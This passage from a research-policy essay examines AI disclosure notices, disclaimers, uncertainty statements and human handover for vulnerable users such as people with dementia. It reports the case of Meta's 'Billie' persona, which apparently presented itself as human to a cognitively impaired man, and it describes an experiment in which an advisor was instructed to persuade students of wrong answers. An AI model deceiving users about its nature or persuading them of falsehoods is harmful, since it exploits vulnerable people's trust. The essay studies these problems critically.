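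The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) only partly address this problem. The law firm Covington describes the draft's test for "obvious" as starting from the average consumer but also taking into account whether older or disabled people are likely to be in the audience. The final guidelines call for notices that people with disabilities can access and for special consideration of anyone vulnerable through age or disability, according to the compliance company TrustArc. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* says the guidelines are not binding, although national authorities are likely to follow them when enforcing the Act.

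AKOS asks providers in its own guidance to adapt the notice to groups such as older people. It also recommends, but does not require, repeating the notice during use, because vulnerable people are more likely to forget that they are talking to a machine. This is the closest the European material comes to addressing what users retain.

Article 5(1)(b) might suit a case like Wongbandue's better, but it is uncertain whether Billie's conduct counts as "exploits". If Billie had sent him the same messages in France, the harm would be clear, and Meta would not need to have intended it, because the ban covers a system's effects as well as its purpose. But Billie flirted with the Reuters reporter too, so Meta could argue that the persona treated everyone alike and took advantage of nobody's confusion. Others could respond that Billie carried on after Wongbandue had mentioned his stroke. An opening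 notice would not settle the matter, since the ban has no exception for companies that displayed one.

California's rule on patient messages, AB 3030, has the strictest requirements on where the notice goes. In an online chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. In a phone call, the patient must hear it at the start and end, and in a letter it goes at the top. Keeping the notice visible is consistent with the consent trial in which people with Alzheimer's disease did better with a summary sheet in front of them. The notice must also explain how to reach a human, which gives the patient something to do. But the law covers only health care providers, and it exempts any message that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed. It does not apply if Margaret asks a general chatbot the question she might have asked her clinic.

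SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, also bases its duty to notify on whether a reasonable person would be misled. It requires a reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are children, but not for adults with dementia. It excludes stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to provoke an emotional response, so it probably doesn't cover Margaret's speaker.

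New York's law has no reasonable-person test, and its required message, that the user is not communicating with a human, is plainer than Meta's. The law took effect too late for Wongbandue, who lived in New Jersey, and it might not have changed much for him even if it had applied. The operator need not give the opening notice more than once a day, and the three-hour reminder might never have been due, because his entire transcript ran to about a thousand words. None of the four notice rules expressly forbids a persona to contradict the notice later, though general law on deceptive business practices may.

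In July 2026 two members of the US Senate's aging committee, Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly, wrote to companies including OpenAI and Microsoft. In the letters, which Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published, they asked how each company checks whether older and disabled users understand what its products can do and can tell an AI response from a human one. They cited Wongbandue's death and the case of Joe Riley, a 75-year-old who repeatedly put off recommended cancer treatment after relying on AI tools for medical advice. Nothing in the letters suggests that Riley mistook the tools for people, and if he knew what they were, a label identifying them as AI would not have helped him. The senators asked for replies by 31 August, but the letters don't legally require the companies to test anything.

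### How often models warn

The laws above concern labels that a company attaches to a product, but a model can also include a warning in its answer. In the best-known study of such warnings, *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions, three times each. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

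The trend is clear, but the yearly figures are based on few models. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024 one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers and probably accounts for most of that year's average. Two of the four models from 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, included none.

The most recent audit appears to contradict this. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 mental health cases, each in three versions, as if a clinician, a caregiver or the patient were asking. They asked 41 models five questions about each version, three times per question, and collected 35,055 answers. A language model then checked the answers for warnings. By its count, 85% advised seeing a professional, and 11% included a statement that the answering model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified to give medical advice.

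Most of the difference between 85% and 0.97% comes from what the researchers counted. Sharma and colleagues counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified, and deliberately excluded advice to consult a doctor. Their 0.97% should therefore be compared with the audit's 11%.

Differences in the questions and the models probably explain much of the remaining gap. Flathers and colleagues asked only about mental health, where disclaimers have been relatively common. Their average also combines very different models. Of the 41 models, 21 gave the "not a doctor" type of disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave it in 91%. Both teams tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its results show how much the questions matter. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 80.7% of its mental health answers, while Flathers and colleagues found them in 24%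 of its answers to caregivers and 12% of its answers to patients.

Together, the two studies suggest that many models have dropped the statement about themselves but kept the referral. Among the OpenAI models in the audit, GPT-3.5 Turbo advised patients to see a professional in 94% of answers, and the three versions of GPT-5.6 did so in all of theirs, yet their "not a doctor" rate was 1% or lower. But Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across all the developers, so this is not true of every company.

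For Margaret, the referral is the more useful half because it at least mentions something she could do. But when a model adds it to 95% of its answers to patients and caregivers, it is close to a fixed notice itself, and users cannot tell from it which answers are risky. The 85% figure is also uncertain. Human coders who checked 200 of the answers found advice to see a professional in 74% of them, compared with 85% for the language model, and the coders agreed with each other on only 77% of answers.

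Questions like Margaret's seem to attract few disclaimers. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, questions on medication safety and drug interactions had the lowest disclaimer rate of any category, 2.5% across all years. In the audit, by contrast, the "not a doctor" statement was most common after questions about medication, at 21%. But those users were asking which drug the model would recommend, while Margaret is asking about tablets she already has.

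Both teams sent their questions through the developers' programming interfaces, which return only the model's text, so neither examined what users see around the answer. A company may have moved the warning from the answer to a line under the chat window, and neither study would have recorded it.

### What warnings do to trust

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared that line under the window with more detailed warnings. The study randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. The baseline group saw only the label "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a mock chatbot. The other four first worked through a series of cards about the risks of language models. Each card named and explained a risk, showed a conversation in which it arose and described what was wrong with the answer. Two groups had cards about AI risks in general, and two had cards about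 health risks. Within each pair, one group also had cards on why the risks arise, for example because a model generates text from probabilities.

Everyone then clicked through the same five scripted conversations about diabetes, depression, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. Afterwards they answered 11 items about their trust in AI for health information and one about their confidence in deciding when to use it.

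The cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a standardised effect of −0.45, or a little under half the typical spread between people. Health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 more than general ones on the same standardised measure. Explaining why the risks arise made no clear difference.

Confidence averaged 3.97 in the baseline group and 3.85 among people who had seen cards, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhou and colleagues had predicted that it would rise. The written comments suggest why it didn't, since many participants concluded that they should verify important information but few said what they would check or how. The cards explained at length what could go wrong but gave little advice on what to do about it. A meta-analysis of 127 studies, cited in the paper, found that frightening messages work better when they also tell people what to do.

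The cards' effects varied with what people already knew. In the baseline group, without the cards, people with the poorest understanding of language models trusted them most and felt surest about when to rely on them. The cards lowered trust most among people with similarly poor understanding, as a corrective warning should. But confidence rose only among people who scored well on AI literacy. Presumably they could connect a risk such as invented sources to their own habits and decide which questions to stop asking, while others learned that there was a problem but not which of their own uses it affected.

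A second difference concerned need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People low on this scale became less confident after the cards. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as the warning backfiring, but it may be partly an improvement, because someone who has been too sure of when to trust a chatbot ought to become less sure. The results don't separate the two effects, because no participant had to accept or reject an answer that was right or wrong.

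These findings about different kinds of people are also less secure than the main result. AI literacy was measured with a two-question quiz. The team ran at least ten exploratory tests, and with that many, some can look significant by chance. After a strict correction for ten tests, only the link between AI literacy and confidence would remain significant.

This experiment cannot show whether the label itself has a useful effect, because no group went without a warning. All the groups saw the same conversations, and the baseline group's only warning was the label. The paper cites earlier experiments in which disclaimers that stayed on screen reduced over-reliance, though the effect varied between tasks and users.

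The cards also had no measurable effect on how comfortable people were using a chatbot, relative to a search engine, for emotional companionship, the kind of conversation that led to Wongbandue's death. They did make people less comfortable using one for medical questions and for tips on managing a condition such as arthritis. For companionship, people preferred the chatbot with or without the cards. That comparison was always likely to favour the chatbot, because a search engine offers little companionship. Still, lonely people may care less about factual errors than about having something to talk to.

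### Moving the warning

There is little evidence on whether making the label bigger or putting it first would make it more effective. For *The Transparency Trap*, an exploratory study, the Californian school student Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Each text had no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end or a banner at the top.

People rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.23 for small print, 3.40 for bold and 3.26 for the banner, and the differences were not significant. When there was no disclaimer, people still rated its influence at 3.12, so they were evidently not reporting the effect of a disclaimer they had read. The study therefore provides little evidence about placement, but stronger evidence that asking people whether a warning worked can mislead.

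Todkar also suggests that a disclaimer can raise trust by making a system look honest about its limits. This is plausible, and one respondent said it, but the ratings do not establish it. They also do not establish that people have learned to ignore banners on AI text, a claim based on an influence rating of 3.11 with the banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer.

### Who took part

Neither experiment shows how people with cognitive impairment respond to a warning. Zhou and colleagues did not report measuring memory or impairment, and only 24 of their 500 participants were 65 or older. They recruited through an online research platform, from people who had completed at least 99% of their earlier tasks, and excluded 40 recruits who failed an attention check. Such a check is a sensible way to exclude people who click carelessly, but it would also exclude someone who lost track of the task halfway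 through the 24-minute study, as Margaret might. Todkar's respondents were mostly young adults, and most had a master's degree.

Some participants may have had an undetected impairment, but too few to support conclusions about impaired users. People with a low need for cognition are not a good proxy for them, because a retired engineer with dementia may have enjoyed hard thinking all his life and still be unable to follow a card about how language models generate text. Low scores on the two-question quiz are not a good proxy either, because someone who knows little about AI may still be able to retain an explanation of it.

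The cards would probably need rewriting before anyone tried them with impaired users. Zhou and colleagues took the content from academic lists of risks and kept the original language, and they acknowledge that people without a technical background may find parts of it hard. Even in this sample, some people misread the cards. One participant thought an example about privacy meant that an AI could pull up a real person's medical records.

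### Should disclaimers be compulsory?

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. They argue that even accurate models make mistakes, and that users are more likely to mistake a fluent answer for a doctor's opinion without a reminder. They also found that the image-reading models with the most accurate diagnoses tended to warn least. As models improve, people may therefore see fewer warnings while having more reason to trust the answers.

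The argument shows that users need some protection, but not that a disclaimer provides it, because the study counted warnings and did not observe anyone reading them. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues offers only limited support for disclaimers. The cards lowered trust, and people had to work through them one at a time, waiting five seconds before they could respond to each. A law requiring "AI can make mistakes" in every chat window would give everyone the notice the baseline group had, without the cards.

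Margaret listens for only a few seconds, and if her assistant said "I am an AI and not a medical professional", it would also use up some of that time without helping her decide about the tablets. Neither experiment tested whether people stop noticing a sentence that comes with every answer, since participants in one saw the cards only once and those in the other rated about ten short texts in a single sitting.

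There are still decent reasons to require a notice that the user is dealing with a machine. It is cheap, it can inform a relative who picks up the user's phone, and a regulator can easily check whether a company displayed it. Checking whether users understood it is much harder, which may be why none of the laws mentions comprehension. A law that made companies verify each user's understanding would push them to test and record users' mental abilities, which many users would reasonably object to.

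European medicines law suggests a way to check that notices are clear without assessing each reader. Directive 2001/83/EC requires the leaflet in a medicine packet to reflect consultation with the patients it is meant for, to ensure that it is clear and easy to use. A similar rule for companion chatbots and medication assistants would require companies to test their notices on a sample of people with mild cognitive impairment or early dementia before release, and to publish how many could afterwards explain what the notice meant.

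Wongbandue's case also suggests a simpler rule, that a chatbot must never claim to be human and must answer truthfully when a user sincerely asks. This rule would not depend on the user noticing a label or remembering it from an earlier conversation. Wongbandue asked more than once, and an honest answer would have come when he was waiting for one. He might not have believed it, or might have forgotten it by the time he packed his bag, but it would have given him a better chance than the line at the top of the chat did.

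## Saying how certain an answer is

A fixed notice gives the same warning about a sound answer and a dangerous one. An assistant could instead tell Margaret how sure it is each time she asks a question. This would help her only if the assistant's stated confidence roughly matches how often it is right, and if she can use it to decide what to do about her tablets. Researchers know a good deal about measuring a system's confidence, but much less about getting people to use that information well.

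### Measuring calibration

Suppose a health chatbot gives ten answers, says it is 90% sure of each and gets six right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 percentage points. If it had said 60% each time, it would have been perfectly calibrated. A model that is right more often than its stated confidence implies is also poorly calibrated. As Nizri, Azaria and colleagues explain in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), when a well-calibrated model gives an 80% chance of rain, it should rain on about 80% of those days.

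Two scores are in common use, and lower is better for both. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, with larger groups counting for more. The chatbot's ten answers form a single group, so its error is 0.30. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence in each answer and its result, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

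| Stated confidence | Six right answers | Four wrong answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 6 × 0.1² = 0.06 | 4 × 0.9² = 3.24 | 3.30 ÷ 10 = 0.33 |
| 60% every time | 6 × 0.4² = 0.96 | 4 × 0.6² = 1.44 | 2.40 ÷ 10 = 0.24 |
| 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 4 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.6² = 0.88 | 1 × 0.8² + 3 × 0.4² = 1.12 | 2.00 ÷ 10 = 0.20 |

The last row shows why calibration is not enough. A chatbot that says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which answers to check. The chatbot in the last row is equally well calibrated and also points users to the five answers that contain three of the four mistakes. Researchers measure how well a chatbot separates right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than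 chance, and 1 is perfect.

Even a well-calibrated answer can be too uncertain to act on. If Margaret's assistant is perfectly calibrated and is 90% sure every evening that she has had her tablets, it will be wrong on about three evenings a month.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three main ways to get a confidence figure from a language model.

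The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. This needs no access to the model's workings. But the model generates the percentage as text, just as it generates the answer, and nothing guarantees that the percentage matches how often the model is right. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about medical images, calls stated confidence the most practical method for deployed systems, but reports that it is poorly calibrated without further training.

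Another way is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. The software has to compare meanings, because "yes, at seven" and "you've already had them" are the same answer in different words. Each extra answer takes computing time. The method fails when the model repeats the same mistake. If the log wrongly records "evening tablets: done", Margaret's assistant could say yes every time.

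Developers can also use internal signals, such as the probability the model assigns to each word as it writes. These probabilities are easy to collect when the model's maker provides them, but they measure how predictable each word was, not whether the claim is true. For example, when "tablet" and "pill" fit a sentence equally well, the model will assign both a low probability, even though the medical advice is the same with either word.

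A model's internal signals can greatly overstate its accuracy. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) examines a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out from 24. The probabilities behind the AI's choices averaged 97%, but only 53% of the choices were right. Asking the model separately to spread its confidence over the possible pieces cut the calibration error from 0.44 to 0.15. Even then, its score for telling right choices from wrong ones was only 0.65.

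In the puzzle, vague instructions appropriately lowered the models' confidence, but similar-looking pieces barely changed it, even though they raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. If the same happens with medicines that have similar names, an assistant could confuse two of them and still sound as sure as usual.

It is hard to say how well current models do on health questions. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) points out that earlier medical benchmarks measured confidence only after giving the model all the relevant facts. Real users give them a few at a time. The man just home from surgery might ask about a painkiller and mention two messages later that he has kidney disease. A good chatbot's confidence should change when he mentions the disease, and benchmarks that provide all the facts at once can't test this.

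Newer models get more answers right, and this alone can improve their calibration. A model that always reports 90% confidence becomes perfectly calibrated once 90% of its answers are right, but that figure doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong.

### From a number to words

The assistant has to tell Margaret aloud how confident it is. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) asked models to give their confidence either as a percentage or as a term from a list, and used a table to convert each term into a probability. Margaret has no such table, and one listener may take "probably" to mean slightly better than even while another takes it to mean nearly certain. "I'm not sure" is vaguer still, because it leaves out how unsure the assistant is and which part of the answer it doubts.

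Percentages are more exact, but people don't take them at face value either. Prospect theory, a model of choice from behavioural economics, holds that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Nizri and colleagues use its standard formula, in which a stated probability p has the psychological weight

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ at 0.71, an earlier estimate for Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 5% like about 11%.

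The researchers tried reversing this distortion by showing people adjusted numbers, such as a figure near 90% when the calibrated estimate was 80%. In one of their two experiments, 150 online workers saw rain forecasts and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. The adjusted numbers brought people's decisions closer to the forecasts, which calibration alone did not do. Ratings of trust stayed about the same whichever numbers people saw.

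Adjusting a stated probability to get the right reaction from a user is hard to defend as disclosure. An assistant that says 90% when its best estimate is 80% is stating a false number, and it would mislead a daughter or nurse who took the number literally.

Natural frequencies express a probability as a count, such as "six times out of ten". They can help people combine several probabilities, for example to work out what a positive test result means. They help less with a single probability, since "60%" and "six in ten" carry the same information. They also require cases to count. "On six of the last ten evenings when you answered like that, the tablets were gone" would mean something to Margaret's daughter, but the assistant could say it only if someone had been checking the pillbox and recording the result.

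None of the experiments described here compared words, percentages and natural frequencies among older or less numerate people, so choosing a format is a matter of judgement. For Margaret, a short sentence about what the assistant does and doesn't know is probably safest. A figure may suit a caregiver or clinician who asks for one.

The fluency of an answer can also outweigh a hedge, a word or phrase that signals doubt. People who don't know something tend to hesitate or say less, so listeners reasonably treat fluency as a sign of knowledge. But a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) summarises research which found that models answering in English are less accurate when they use words that express certainty.

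Long answers add reasons, and reasons persuade people even when the conclusion is false. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an AI tried to talk students out of a correct answer they were confident about. When the AI only stated the wrong answer, 17% of them adopted it, compared with 42% when it could argue for that answer in a conversation. The conversations were interactive as well as longer, so length alone may not explain the difference. Someone with a poor memory may also forget a "probably" in the first sentence of a long answer by the time they reach the last.

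### Whether expressed doubt improves decisions

Expressed doubt leads to appropriate reliance only if people reject more of the wrong answers and still accept the right ones.

Researchers disagree about what one often-cited experiment showed. Kim and colleagues compared confident answers with answers that began with hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…". According to Villavicencio and colleagues, this wording made people rely on the model less when it was wrong, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but…" was less effective. Poelitz and colleagues say the experiment showed that hedges lowered acceptance without improving accuracy.

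Their own experiment suggests the result depends on where the hedges go. They showed 210 people recorded moves from the puzzle game and asked whether the AI had picked the right piece and how they would respond. People who saw only the AI's usual messages, without the board, accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Another group saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely and added a hedge when the move was wrong. This group accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones.

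That is a large improvement, but the researchers knew which moves were wrong and placed the hedges themselves. When they used the model's uncertainty to decide where to hedge, the benefit disappeared. This signal scored about 0.55 for identifying errors, barely better than chance. People deferred to the hedges without making better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good.

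If an assistant gets four of ten answers wrong and hedges on four of the ten at random, it will hedge, on average, on 1.6 of the wrong answers and 2.4 of the right ones. Users then doubt some good advice, and they may assume the other wrong answers are safe because they have no hedge.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it helps to show people which part of an answer is doubtful, using 192 American graduates who did not work in medicine. Each answered eight hard medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no information about uncertainty, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

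| Uncertainty shown | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Own final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading on individual words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the three displays made people significantly more accurate. Shading individual words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and agreement rose for both right and wrong answers. People may have taken the unshaded words as confirmed, though the experiment did not test this. With a single score for the whole answer, people accepted fewer right answers and slightly more wrong ones, but these differences could be chance.

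Showing an uncertainty score for each reasoning step didn't change people's agreement with the AI, but it made them check its answers less. They clicked on a source link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that a clear diagram of the reasoning let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. For medical questions, less checking is a bad result when people are no more accurate.

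The displays differed in design and in the source of their scores, as well as in level of detail. The word shading came from internal probabilities, while the other scores came from the model's own statements. The researchers also did not choose answers for the quality of their uncertainty scores, because they wanted to reflect how current methods behave, including their overconfidence. The experiment therefore tested typical scores, and better ones might have helped.

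Even experienced people have trouble using an AI's stated confidence to judge its answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) had 23 experienced trivia players compete alongside 16 AI agents. One agent interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, when the correct answer was Christ. When players and an agent disagreed, the agent's stated confidence was almost useless for deciding who was right. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped more, and players dropped their wrong answers 12% more often after seeing them.

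When one of their two AI teammates agreed with their wrong answer, the same players failed to switch to a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Likewise, if Margaret already believes that she has taken her tablets, hearing "I think so, but I'm not certain" might settle the question for her, because the assistant seems to agree.

Outside the laboratory, uncertain wording seems only weakly linked to whether users check an answer. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers and the messages users sent next. Users questioned or disputed 29% of the answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation. They did both more often when the wording was uncertain, with a slight tilt towards questions such as "are you sure?" over open disagreement. This is only a correlation, and hard questions may produce both uncertain answers and sceptical users.

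The chat logs also can't show whether anyone rang a pharmacist. Asking the chatbot a follow-up question is a weak check, because the same system answers it. If Margaret asks her assistant whether it is sure, it will look at the same log entry again.

### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

Jones and colleagues found that people can learn from experience which assistants to trust, but only if someone tells them when an assistant was wrong. People who get this feedback might not need hedges.

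Psychology students answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI advisor that ran on GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed the advisor to argue for a particular answer in each conversation. Depending on the student's group, it argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer.

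In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the advisor persuaded 95% of those for whom it had been right all four previous times and 61% of those for whom it had been wrong all four times. Among another 128 students, who received no feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

The fifth question in these experiments was one the student had felt unsure about, which made persuasion easy. A third experiment, with 420 students, instead used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. When students received feedback, an advisor that had been right had far more influence than one that had been wrong (67% against 21%). Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be chance.

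Much like a fixed notice, the instructions for the first two experiments warned students that the advisor might not always be correct and told them to think critically. In the group without feedback, students rated the always-wrong advisor as mistaken more often than the always-right one, but followed its advice just as readily. So asking users whether they have noticed an assistant's errors is a poor way to find out whether they have stopped relying on it.

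The exact percentages won't carry over to a medication reminder, because most real assistants are not designed to mislead anyone and few are wrong every time. But users probably still need feedback on whether the assistant was right, and Margaret gets none that evening. If her daughter finds the tablets the next morning and explains what happened, Margaret may forget by lunch and trust the assistant as before. Her daughter or the developer therefore has to keep track of the assistant's mistakes.

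### What older adults want to hear

Older adults have said fairly clearly that they prefer evidence to a confidence score. In *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people aged 65 to 78, 12 with mild cognitive impairment and 11 who were their partners. The participants looked at storyboards in which a home robot gave a reminder or an emergency alert and then explained why. A researcher read each explanation aloud.

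The explanations drew on four kinds of information. For a smoke alert, Rosey might mention that the user had once left the stove on, that the smoke detector had gone off, or that the user had walked away from a pan. Or it might say only that it was 95% confident it had detected smoke. Explanations that gave only a confidence level got the fewest positive ratings for both reminders and alerts. When one woman heard that Rosey was 92% confident, she wanted to know "based on what".

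Participants may have objected to the confidence scores because they came without any evidence, so the study doesn't show that older people dislike numbers. One man suggested grouping percentages into ranges such as "very high confidence". Another accepted numbers for factual matters, such as whether he had taken a pill, but not on their own. One participant, worried about a faulty watch, proposed that Rosey report the high heart rate, say that the watch had been wrong before and ask whether the person felt all right. This is a good disclosure because it gives the reason for the doubt and a way to settle it.

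For everyday reminders, participants most often favoured explanations based on what they had told the robot before, which they found warm and attentive. In emergencies, they wanted brief explanations based on sensor readings. The preference for remembered conversations is awkward for medication, because "You told me you'd taken them" sounds kind but relies on the weakest evidence the assistant has.

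The sample was small and unusually well prepared. Nineteen of the 23 participants had a university degree, and nearly all had used a smart speaker. All but one took part with their partner, who could help if they lost track. The researchers saw no strong differences they could attribute to mild cognitive impairment, but they had not designed the study to find any. They asked participants which explanations seemed useful, but did not test whether anyone rejected a false alarm or acted on a real one.

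A larger experiment confirmed the value of sensor evidence but left out confidence scores. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) showed 140 older adults 16 storyboards about a voice assistant called Robin. Robin's explanations cited either past conversations or current sensor readings, and each participant heard them in one of four styles: warm, blunt, lively or reserved. The researchers slowed the speech by 10% and kept a transcript on the screen.

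Participants rated the warm style more favourably than the blunt one, whichever evidence Robin cited. Sensor readings helped most in emergencies. *Who wants to be nagged by AI?* (2026), by the same three researchers, reports that a warm manner did not make the assistant seem more intelligent, and that sensor-based explanations again did better than those based on past conversations.

The warm style makes it harder to convey uncertainty. The researchers made Robin agreeable partly by adding hedges, as in "I thought a reminder now might be helpful." Here "might" is polite and doesn't express doubt about the reminder. If an assistant softens every sentence this way, Margaret can't tell when "might" signals real doubt about her tablets. Developers could keep the friendly tone but use words such as "might" and "I'm not sure" only for uncertain answers.

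### What remains untested in dementia

None of these teams set out to study people with dementia. The closest evidence comes from the 12 people with mild cognitive impairment who commented on Rosey, and they were judging storyboards with a researcher in the conversation. The experiments therefore leave several basic questions open for people with dementia:

- whether they hear a difference between "you took them" and "you probably took them"
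- whether a percentage, a natural frequency or a plain word is easiest for them to use
- whether a hedge makes them check, or makes them anxious and more likely to take a second dose
- whether repeated corrections can teach them to rely less on an unreliable assistant

The consent research suggests that users will quickly forget a hedge, but it did not test hedges. Until someone tests them, the best approach is to give answers that require users to weigh probabilities as little as possible.

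### Rewriting an overconfident answer

Suppose the man just home from surgery asks a chatbot whether he can take paracetamol as well as the painkillers the hospital gave him. An overconfident chatbot might answer, "Yes, paracetamol is safe to combine with most prescription painkillers. Take two tablets every four to six hours, up to eight a day." Most of this is sound general advice, but some prescription painkillers already contain paracetamol, so he could take too much without realising it.

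A better answer would be: "Your hospital tablets may already contain paracetamol. I can't tell, because I don't know what they're called. Before you take anything else, read me the name on the box."

In the new version, the chatbot says which part is doubtful, explains why and asks for one thing. It leaves out the true but reassuring general advice because a drowsy man might remember only the "yes". It also gives no percentage. It could estimate how often hospitals prescribe tablets that contain paracetamol, but the man doesn't need an estimate when he can check the box.

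For Margaret, the instruction should probably come first, as the consent research suggests. The word-shading experiment shows that pointing to the doubtful part doesn't always make people more careful. But this answer also tells him what to do about the doubt, and he can do it from his bed. If he asks whether his wound should be bleeding this much, he has no box to read, so the chatbot should decline to judge and help him reach someone who can.

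## Saying what the system cannot do, and passing the user to a person

The chatbot can't assess the man's bleeding wound because it can't see it. Better wording about uncertainty won't help him, and a mistaken "that's normal" could delay his care by hours.

### Four ways to state a boundary

A system can state a limit before the user asks anything, when a request comes close to the limit, when it refuses a request, or when it hands the matter to a person. The table gives example wording of each statement for Margaret's assistant, though nobody has tested it.

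| Form | What triggers it | What Margaret hears | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope statement | First use, or a change in what the system can do | "I can remind you about your tablets. I can't see whether you take them." | Her daughter gets the same information in writing |
| Reminder near the edge | A request the system can only partly answer | "Your list says one white tablet at seven. I can't tell whether you've had it." | The assistant asks her to look in tonight's compartment |
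| Refusal | A request where a wrong answer could do harm | "I can't decide about a second dose. Let's ask Anna before you take any more." | The assistant offers to ring her daughter |
| Handover | Possible danger, or a refusal that leaves her stuck | "I'm ringing Anna now. Stay in your chair." | A person answers and takes over, or the assistant tries someone else |

The scope statement helps Margaret least. It is a fixed notice with better content, so she would still have to remember it for weeks. It could be more useful to her daughter, who may decide to ring at nine each evening if she learns on the first day that the speaker can't see the tablets.

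Reminders and refusals work only if the system detects that it is near the limit of what it can do, and its stated confidence is a poor guide to that. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots rated how urgently people in mental distress needed care and how confident they were in each answer. Confidence was high in 95.6% of 1,665 answers, including all 23 that underestimated the urgency of an emergency. A rule that passes the user to a person when confidence is low would have missed all 23.

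Developers could instead use a list of topics that always lead to a handover, such as bleeding, chest pain or an extra dose. But even a trigger for a single topic can be unreliable. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health has a banner that links users to the American suicide and crisis line. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts, each in 16 variants, and the banner appeared for only four of the 14. When a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills described only his symptoms, the banner appeared all 16 times, but it never appeared when he added that his blood tests were normal.

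If the assistant only refuses, Margaret still has the same question and the tablets in front of her. Handover is the only one of the four that can still work after she has forgotten what the assistant told her.

### What a companion robot can sense

Users have trouble guessing a system's physical limits, even though these are easy to state. A robot that asks its owner how they slept seems to be paying attention, so they may expect it to notice a fall, call for help and check that they have swallowed a pill.

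Hyodol is a stuffed doll in the shape of a seven-year-old child, which South Korean welfare agencies give to older people living alone. It reminds them about meals and medicines, and an infrared sensor in its neck registers movement. If the sensor detects none for a while, the doll alerts the caregivers registered on an app. *The Robotic Multi-Care Network* (2024), an independent field study, reports that many alerts are false, because the doll is upside down or has clothes over it. An alert therefore means only that the doll has detected no movement. Also, a woman who has broken her hip but is still moving her arms might not trigger an alert.

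Fortune (2023) describes a woman who fell in her TV room and called out. ElliQ, a talking tabletop device, responded to her voice by dialling her neighbour, then her daughter in another state. But she was conscious and within earshot, so her case is weak evidence that the device could help someone who passes out in the bathroom.

ElliQ needs electricity and a stable Wi-Fi connection and works only in English, according to a New York State flyer (Hoodline, 2026). If the Wi-Fi fails, a user who has forgotten the flyer may call out to ElliQ and wait. The device should say aloud that it can't reach anyone, and the company's server should alert a caregiver when a device goes offline. Hyodol's app already shows disconnected dolls in grey, but only the caregiver sees the app.

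Neither hearing nor a motion sensor can confirm that someone has swallowed a pill, so both robots share this limit with Margaret's speaker.

### ElliQ and Hyodol in people's homes

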